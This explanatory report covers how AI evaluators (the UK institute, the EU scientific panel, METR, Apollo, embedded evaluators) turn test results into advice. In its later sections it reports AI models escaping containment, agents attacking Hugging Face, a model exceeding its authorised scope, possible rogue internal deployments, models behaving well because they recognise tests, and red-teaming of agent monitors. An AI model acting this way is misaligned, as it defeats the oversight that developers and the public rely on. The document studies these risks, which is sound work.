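The institute has proposed "capability thresholds", levels of ability that should trigger particular precautions. It wants to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. Governments and companies could then argue about the precautions before anyone knew which model they would affect. Once they had agreed, the evaluator would only have to report that a model had crossed the threshold. This would remove much of the pressure on evaluators to argue for action, but only if someone with the authority to set the thresholds did so.

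### From a test score to advice

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. That score and its 95% confidence interval, 74% to 89%, are a finding. A second model might score 87, but two equally good models would differ by at least four points by chance about four times in ten. With 1,000 questions each, the same percentage-point gap would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

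Suppose the questions are about breaking into computer networks. The conclusion "This model could help a beginner attack a company" depends on what beginners can already do without the model and on whether answering questions resembles a real attack. The institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. The recommendation "Delay the release" also depends on what users would lose by waiting.

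ISED says an evaluator should at least report the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The list does not include advice about release. The International Network expects evaluators to make their conclusions clear to policymakers and to justify any claims about real-world effects. Both documents support publishing findings and well-argued conclusions but leave recommendations to others.

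Evaluators may withhold some results from the public. ISED suggests giving governments and developers more detail than the public, because a published method of attack could help criminals. This is a good reason, but the public then can't tell whether a summary is short because the evaluators found little or because they withheld results.

### The EU panel's independence rules

The EU panel has more formal power than the other two bodies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created it to help the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

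The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules do not specifically mention published opinions. Bengio is a member, so the Commission evidently did not consider his support for a ban on superintelligence disqualifying.

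At least ten of the panel's 60 members, including Bengio and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They know the evidence well, but if the panel later reaches the same conclusions as the Report, the agreement will support those conclusions less strongly than agreement between two separate groups would.

The panel also depends on the Commission. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, and the Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the independence rules. As at the FDA, the officials who receive the advice help judge whether the advisers are impartial.

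### What a qualified alert can do

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also send one if a model seems to meet the legal conditions for "systemic risk", for example because training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

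An alert needs the votes of a majority of members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to act. It can ask the company for information, test the model or request changes, but it can also close the alert without acting. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the answer arrives.

An alert is therefore a conclusion that the Commission must consider, even if the experts don't say what should happen to the model. Mosholder had no comparable right at the FDA in 2004.

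The majority rule could still block a warning that only specialists understand. If ten members have studied a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and all ten are alarmed, they need to persuade 21 others. The expert leading one of the panel's tasks needs the support of only one third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the AI Office can refuse the request.

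Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules allow payment only for work the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects a danger that officials have missed would have to investigate it unpaid. Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests that evaluators who gain nothing from the effort of searching will search too little, though a sense of duty or the hope of recognition may partly make up for this.

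### No known alert by November 2026

No qualified alert is publicly known. Neither the European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, nor its account of the meeting on 23 November mentions one. The rules require the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but do not specifically require it to publish alerts, so the panel could have sent one without the public knowing.

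The panel also influenced enforcement by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which AI models had escaped human control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every incident in which a model broke out of containment, whether the incident affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

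An alert might have added little here, because the Commission already knew about the incidents and had begun to act. An alert would matter more if officials had overlooked a danger or preferred not to deal with it. It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised by Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The Irish Times (2026) reported that, in addition to relying on the panel, the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the non-governmental evaluator METR, to help it recognise signs that models might evade human oversight.

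### Does silence reassure people?

The UK institute needs companies to let it test their models early, which gives it a practical reason to avoid public advice about releases. A company might be less willing to give early access if a test could end in a public call for delay. In September 2026 a committee of British MPs planned to ask AI companies whether the law should require independent testing of their models or leave that decision to them, according to the UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). If testing became compulsory, this argument for silence would be much weaker. The EU panel already depends less on companies' goodwill, because the Commission can demand information and impose fines.

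A narrow mandate has a second advantage. Evaluators who know how to test a model may know little about how much a delay would harm hospitals, businesses or national defence. Elected governments are better placed to weigh those harms and have the authority to do so.

The main complaint is that people may take an evaluator's silence about a release as approval. For example, a minister might think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An institute then tests the model and publishes scores without advice. If the minister assumes that the institute would have objected to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, silence seems much more likely for a safe model, and the minister's estimate falls to about 5%. But if the institute never objects to releases, its silence provides no information, and only the scores should change the estimate from 20%. A minister who would act at 10%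 therefore does nothing because they misunderstood the institute's job.

There is little direct evidence of how often officials make this mistake. They may understand the institute's role well. Journalists and voters are more likely to misread a phrase such as "tested by the government". A company also has a reason to mention the test in its publicity and leave out the test's limits.

Evaluators can make readers less likely to mistake the absence of advice for a finding that the model is safe, without taking a position on its release. They can say next to the results that they never advise for or against a release, list the dangers they did not test for, and say whether they have withheld any findings. They can also publish the probability of serious harm and explain what follows from it. If it is 20%, they could write that a government should act if it thinks a missed danger is more than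 four times as bad as a needless delay. Each government would still have to choose its own ratio.

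## METR and the dispute over whether AI evaluators should advocate

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and has no legal power over the companies that make them. It says it publishes evidence about AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", so it isn't neutral about whether a catastrophe happens. But it tries to inform decisions and generally doesn't campaign for particular ones. Some people who share its fears think this restraint does harm.

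### A headline that went against expectations

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

*Notes on Scientific Communication at METR*, published that August, explained how METR had chosen a headline for this result. An evaluator can report the data and let readers draw their own conclusions, but hurried readers will often draw the wrong ones. It can instead state the conclusion it thinks is correct, but this misleads everyone if its view of AI is mistaken.

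Many METR researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared for it. They suspected that the slowdown would not hold for later models or other ways of working. The confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, also came close to zero. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened was a much firmer result, so METR considered basing the title of its main graph on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup".

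METR instead started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added details about the programmers and their projects. It had measured the slowdown and trusted the measurement. The result was also hard to reconcile with its earlier research, which showed AI agents completing longer and longer tasks. If METR was overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have hidden evidence of the mistake.

This was a good decision, because readers have more reason to trust an evaluator that prominently reports results its staff did not expect. Still, the wording "AI slows down developers" sounds like a conclusion about programmers in general, when the study found only that AI slowed down these 16 developers. METR foresaw the problem and put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle. Many readers had taken its earlier graph of task lengths to cover all kinds of work, when it covered only software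 tasks that a computer can score.

METR writes short summaries even though they lose detail, because it expects other people to write worse ones if it doesn't. It accepts that "advocacy-shaped" communication can be appropriate, but generally prioritizes accuracy over influence. It also avoids designing tests that its researchers think are meaningless but that would provoke strong emotions.

### What happened to the slowdown

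In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new programmers took 4% less. Chance could explain either result, since both confidence intervals ranged from a speedup to a 9% slowdown.

The larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had left out tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the programmer leaves out the last two tasks, the trial shows a saving of only 5%. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than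 a year earlier, but it could not tell from these data by how much.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR warned that people might be exaggerating. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

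METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. If worries about rapid AI progress had biased their answers, they would probably have reported larger gains. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff gave lower answers because they know how badly programmers judged their own speed in 2025, though it acknowledges that they may be giving that result too much weight.

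### What METR and Apollo let their staff say

In February 2026 METR published part of its confidentiality policy, which limits what staff may say about AI companies. Staff must rely on public information and avoid "overall / blanket statements". They can say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests. They should not say that a company "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability", except in official communication.

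The rule mainly protects secrets. If a researcher who is testing an unreleased model remarks that no company is close to achieving a certain ability, listeners can infer that the model lacks it. But the rule also prevents the people who know a company best from giving their general opinion of it unless METR publishes one.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an online comment that many researchers and company employees, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She thought the main reasons were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power (they might become less keen to collaborate, for example) and a wish to be "neutral experts rather than an advocacy group". Only the last is a choice in favour of neutrality. When an evaluator hasn't criticised a company, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator had no complaint,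 had promised secrecy or was afraid of losing access.

Despite METR's restraint, its leaders can be open about their values. An interview with Barnes by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours opens with the argument that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner.

Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, promises in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to report its findings truthfully and to focus on "justifiable, grounded policy proposals derived from our work". It therefore treats recommendations as part of its job, as long as its evidence supports them.

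Apollo generally asks companies to pay the market rate for evaluations. It refuses payment that depends on the result, which removes the most direct reason to please a client, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free access to their models.

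METR also advises governments. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes suggestions for the US government's AI Action Plan and the testimony that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September 2026.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if criminals modified it. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone could download the model and train it further. OpenAI's researchers therefore planned to train the model themselves for dangerous work in biology and hacking, and they asked METR to review their method.

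METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. One was to check the results on ProtocolQA, a test that involves finding errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten human experts, so a mistake in it could have changed a model's risk rating. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

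OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent item as only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability. OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

All this advice was about how to find out whether the model was dangerous. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Its experience shows that an evaluator can press hard for better tests without taking a side on release, and that a company may listen. But OpenAI had set the limits of the review, including a rule that each recommendation had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR could not have proposed a check that took two months, even if it was the best one.

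### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Anthropic might be too confident that it would notice a model reasoning about harmful goals. It recommended further tests and changes to how the company tracks incidents.

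In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A review conducted after release can use such evidence, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

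METR's review in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's size, wording and choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could increase the danger by greatly speeding up research before automating it completely.

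METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. If METR had reported only that it agreed, it would have left out the most useful part of its review, the criticism of Anthropic's evidence. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey to clear a more capable model, the argument would be just as weak and the conclusion might be false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of corrections Anthropic planned to make, kept the objection about partial automation and noted that the verdict did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

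The summaries of these reviews give no probability for "very low". Readers therefore can't tell whether the risk is below the level at which they would stop a release, whether that level is a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 0.01% chance. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian had the same problem with a vaccine that a scientist had simply called safe. Even a rough range, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000", would give readers more information, though METR might reasonably worry that numbers would make its judgement look more exact than it is.

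### What companies could keep out of METR's reports

OpenAI had the right to approve some of METR's reports about its models before METR published them. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft from its gpt-oss review, but said its conclusions had not changed. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR judged a low-risk improvement on earlier models.

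METR's Lucas Sato defended company review after readers asked about the GPT-5 report. Sato said METR had cut some checklist details, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report, but that these cuts had not affected the conclusions or tone. He thought company review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

METR obtained more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which confidential information it could publish. They could comment on the public report but had no right to approve it.

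METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The agreement also let any company leave without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its information. METR said its need for good relations with the companies had influenced this offer and some of its writing choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

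Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normally good editing. It creates a bias only if METR was less strict with weak claims that flattered the companies, and METR did not say whether it was. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which one had the worst monitoring, and METR deliberately made this hard to work out from the report.

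METR stood by its conclusions and argued that the companies had given it more access and editorial independence than in its earlier work. It also wanted clearer disclosure rules for future assessments, and recommended that the whole industry adopt regular outside assessments. METR would gain influence if companies followed this advice, but the advice would be good even if other organisations did all the work.

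### Testing a model and judging the evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which also reviews AI companies' safety claims, has suggested a distinction that helps clarify METR's role. An outside assessor can generate new facts, for example by testing a model, or analyse evidence that mostly comes from other people. He thinks the two jobs need different skills and sees no strong reason for one organisation to do both.

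Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out. "The model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks" is a factual claim, though readers may have to trust the assessor that it is true. Readers of "Based on private information, the risk is low" also have to trust the assessor's judgement. Shlegeris calls this approach "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and plans to find a better name. It can give the public a conclusion about a company even when the company would never publish the evidence.

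This is how he classifies four of METR's activities:

| Activity | Type of work | Does the conclusion rely on the company's secrets? | Can readers compare companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Generating facts | No | Easily |
| Attempts to get past Anthropic's monitoring | Generating facts | Yes | With difficulty |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Analysing evidence | Yes | With difficulty |
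| Frontier Risk Report | Both | Slightly | With great difficulty, by design |

The capability tests come closest to neutral measurement, and readers can use them to draw their own conclusions. The reviews require readers to trust METR more, and METR earns that trust mainly by explaining where it disagreed with the company. Shlegeris thinks easy comparisons suit an assessor who wants to put pressure on companies. They are less suitable for an assessor who needs confidential information to estimate the overall risk, because companies will share less if they expect to come last in a ranking.

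Assessors also have to decide whether to give a company a bad score for withholding information. If the assessor makes its best guess, a company with terrible security does better by keeping quiet. If the assessor assumes the worst, the company's employees may know that the score is wrong and stop taking the assessor seriously. The ranking site AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the site less credible. An assessor could avoid some of these problems by publishing its best estimate of the risk and a separate score for openness.

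### Does careful testing make people complacent?

One critic, who advises a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, argues that evaluators do more harm than good. He says they rarely mention human extinction, although many of them worry about it, and that the public takes their silence as a sign that the danger isn't urgent. He thinks a short public warning signed by leading AI scientists is more useful than a technical result without context.

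METR tried to prevent one version of this mistake after its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, when it said that nobody should consider it to have audited those models. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation or the right to publish its findings. Barnes said METR did not want to "safety-wash", meaning to make companies look safer than they are. METR now also warns on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, which makes the criticism that it stays silent less fair than it may once have been.

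A commenter who partly agreed with the critic went further, suggesting that it might be kinder to choose facts that alarm people. The commenter argued that someone who knows little about AI may relax on hearing that a particular model can't yet cause a catastrophe, and later wish the speaker had pushed them to worry. The commenter admitted that such reasoning is a poor basis for decisions. Also, once listeners know that an evaluator passes on only alarming facts, they will discount its alarms, as with the campaigning analysts who always said "harmful" in the earlier example. METR took a better approach in the Frontier Risk Report by stating what the agents could not yet do and, in the same summary, that it expected them to become more dangerous within months.

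### Who has to prove what

The same critic says evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. He argues that when leading scientists warn of extinction and agree on little else, companies should have to show their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators, he says, instead accept that a company may continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous.

The default rule for releasing a model can matter more than the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 60% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger is still about 2%. The company could then release the model under a rule that allows anything not shown to be dangerous, but not under a rule that requires it to get the risk below 1%.

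Commenters replied that evaluators did not choose the default. In countries such as the United States and Britain, a new activity is generally legal until lawmakers restrict it, so the public has to persuade them to do so. US drug law took decades to put the burden of proof on manufacturers, and a major reform in 1962 followed public outrage over a drug disaster. This is a fair point about who can change the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right.

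The charge also fits METR's capability tests better than its reviews. In the reviews, Anthropic has to argue that its models are safe, and METR looks for holes in the argument. METR's complaint in May 2026 was that Anthropic had not proved its case, though Anthropic could keep selling the model whether or not it did.

### Would campaigning have worked better?

Evaluations matter only if someone acts on them, and critics say that for years nobody was required to. Many people in AI safety hoped that companies and governments would promise to stop or slow down if tests showed a particular danger. Another critic considers this plan a failure because there are still no clear tests and no firm promises tied to them. He thinks the people who built the tests should have told politicians directly that AI was moving too fast.

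Defenders pointed out that the EU, California and New York have passed AI laws, and argued that lawmakers can more easily require outside testing when organisations already know how to do it. A supporter of the original plan said political support for slowing AI had been much weaker than he had hoped. He thought this was an even worse sign for campaigns to pause AI immediately. A METR staff member said the organisation aimed to explain rather than persuade, so that people would have good information if governments later became more willing to act.

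The claim that the necessary laws don't exist is now too strong, at least in Europe, where the Commission has powers over AI companies. The wider disagreement is harder to settle, because it depends on how politicians would have responded if METR's people and money had gone into campaigning. Those resources are not trivial, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

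The critics also listed more than a dozen METR employees with long histories in the AI safety movement. METR replied that few of them had been working full-time on technical safety research when it hired them. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because these critics think the movement has a greater shortage of good communicators and organisers than of technical researchers.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the companies?

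Companies decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they may publish. Many evaluators used to work at these companies or have friends there. The critic who advises the campaign group says insiders told him they could not criticise AI companies in public without losing access to their models. He concludes that evaluators provide free testing and good publicity while the companies give up almost nothing.

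One commenter replied that regulators and the industries they oversee often exchange staff because few people have the necessary expertise. He thought critics should judge evaluators by their actions rather than their connections, but he agreed that the fear of losing access was a serious problem. METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report supports the concern about access.

An evaluator that campaigned would still be just as dependent on access to AI companies, and might lose it. It therefore helps to have organisations in different positions, though a legal right of access would help more. Shlegeris says that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with AI companies, so being shut out would not threaten its existence. A group like that can criticise a company more freely, while METR can report things that outsiders would never see.

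### Measurements that help investors

A former contributor to METR's tests makes a different complaint about neutral measurement. The critic argues that graphs like METR's most famous one are more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, who can already see what AI does by using it. That graph shows that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has grown exponentially. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia cited this trend as a reason to bet on AI agents.

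He also fears that the forecast will help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling, and chip companies then invested to keep up that pace. AI companies might likewise treat METR's graph as a target, even if they don't train their models on its tests.

The critic himself gives the best counterargument, that governments also use the graph and may respond more responsibly than investors do. Another reader pointed out that METR published the graph in March 2025, after companies had released the models on it, so it could not have caused that progress. It may have sped up progress since then, but the effect would be hard to detect because companies already had strong commercial reasons to build more capable agents.

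If METR had published only results that discouraged investment, it would have emphasized the 2025 slowdown result and withheld the graph. Governments would have had a poor idea of how fast AI was improving, and anyone who found out would have had good reason to distrust METR's next warning.

The critic wants METR to spend less time measuring general ability and more on tests that imply how companies should build AI, such as whether people can monitor what a model is doing. He does not want it to hide results. Choosing what to test depends on values, but METR can choose before it knows the results and then report whatever it finds. It has already done some of this work. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

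## Safety advice in AI companies' release decisions

When METR finds a weakness at OpenAI or Anthropic, the company's own executives decide what to do about it. Both companies have procedures for turning test results into advice and then into a decision. In September 2026 they also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The terms announced since then detail what these evaluators may see and publish, but mostly don't specify whether anyone has to act on their findings.

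### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so some details may have changed. In the version of April 2025, a release decision has six steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities.
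2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, or asks for more tests.
3. If it has, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends a release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides.
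6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group therefore gives both a conclusion and a recommendation, but it has no vote. This resembles the arrangement that works best in Che and Kartik's model, in which an informed adviser has to persuade someone else. Executives can decide without the group, so it can't block a release by withholding its advice.

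Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a "system card", a report on the model's tests and safeguards that often includes the group's view of the capability level. Outsiders rarely learn whether the group and the executives disagreed about the release itself.

When executives disagree with the group, the board needs to know why, as well as what they decided. A chief executive who releases a model against the group's advice may accept its estimate of the danger but worry more about delay, or may share its values but think the danger less likely. If the board learns only that the executives overruled the group, it can't tell whether to question their values or their evidence.

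When OpenAI changed its legal structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Lost sales should therefore not count towards the cost of a needless delay in the threshold formula. But directors could still argue that a delay harms the mission, for example by letting a less careful company take the lead.

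Some important decisions come long before a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies to some models the company uses only internally, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff track signs of misbehaviour during training and use them to decide whether to continue or change course. A committee that sees only the finished model would have no say in those choices.

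### Anthropic's risk reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and internal and external experts commented on them. The two officers shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

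The version in force since then relies on risk reports like those METR reviewed. Semafor reported that this version also dropped a promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reviewer may therefore convince Anthropic that its safeguards are too weak and still not persuade it to pause.

### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

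In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Someone then had to judge what this finding meant for ordinary use and whether the risk outweighed the benefits of releasing the model on time.

No recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group about this model is publicly known. The group may have advised against the release and persuaded the executives, or the executives may have acted before it gave advice or gone further than it suggested. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model because of its own tests, but it is poor evidence of the group's influence. OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure at the time, after a summer of incidents.

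OpenAI's later system cards, for GPT-6.2, cover tests of whether agents exceed their permissions or attack systems outside their task. But a model that is never released may never get a system card, so outsiders may learn least about the cases in which safety advice stopped a release.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. The developer writes the case and reviewers look for gaps in it. The developer is openly an advocate, so readers have no reason to mistake the case for a neutral report.

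Both companies use outsiders in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. For example, OpenAI's announcement of Apollo Research's current assignment, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims for Apollo to assess. "Subversion" here means a model secretly working against its developers' intentions.

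- Training did not give the model a reason to attempt subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to tell.

The second and third claims mean little without the fourth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being subversive before testing, and tests and internal use then reveal nothing suspicious. If OpenAI's checks would catch 90% of subversive models and never flag a harmless one, the probability falls to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, it falls to about 7%. An executive willing to accept a risk of up to 5% would release the model in the first case but not in the second, although the test results are the same.

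A safety case has to explain how the test results support the claim that the model is safe, so reviewers can challenge the reasoning. METR, for example, accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected much of the argument for it. A neutral report could list the tests that found no problems without that explanation and leave readers to work out whether they show the model is safe.

Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in its design. The people involved had assumed that a plane with such a long record was safe, and treated the case as paperwork. Reviewers are unlikely to catch this kind of mistake if they share the developer's assumptions or see only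 the evidence the developer selects.

A safety case also needs someone who can reject it. A nuclear regulator can refuse permission to run a reactor if the operator's case fails. At an AI company, the executives who want to release the model usually decide whether the case for releasing it is good enough.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models, often in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. It had already reduced the scope of its work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators.

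According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught what happened at Hugging Face, because the causes arose much earlier in development. More testing time at the end would therefore not have helped. In July Apollo had proposed letting outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, then its training data, and finally the developer's conduct. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains that this last review would record each warning sign the developer saw and how it responded. The review would therefore show whether anyone acted on earlier safety advice, which a test of the model can't show.

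In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, CNBC reported. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic soon appointed the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work of testing safeguards and assessing whether models will behave in line with human values. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators can observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

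Accenture was already one of Anthropic's business partners. In December 2025 the two companies had formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

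The letter's rule is a good one. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a damning report from Faculty could hurt another part of the firm. The public therefore has a clear reason to doubt a favourable verdict from Faculty, as it did with the FDA advisers who had ties only to the company under review.

Accenture's size may protect it a little. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, while Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic's fees, though it would also lose the partnership.

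Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the work, but it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. It was also discussing pilots that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule that companies can pay for an audit but can't choose the auditor. That would remove much of the auditor's incentive to please the company, because the company could not reward leniency with more work.

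### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to thezvi, the three were safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

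Both accounts could be true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether they were careless with secrets or OpenAI punished them for being helpful.

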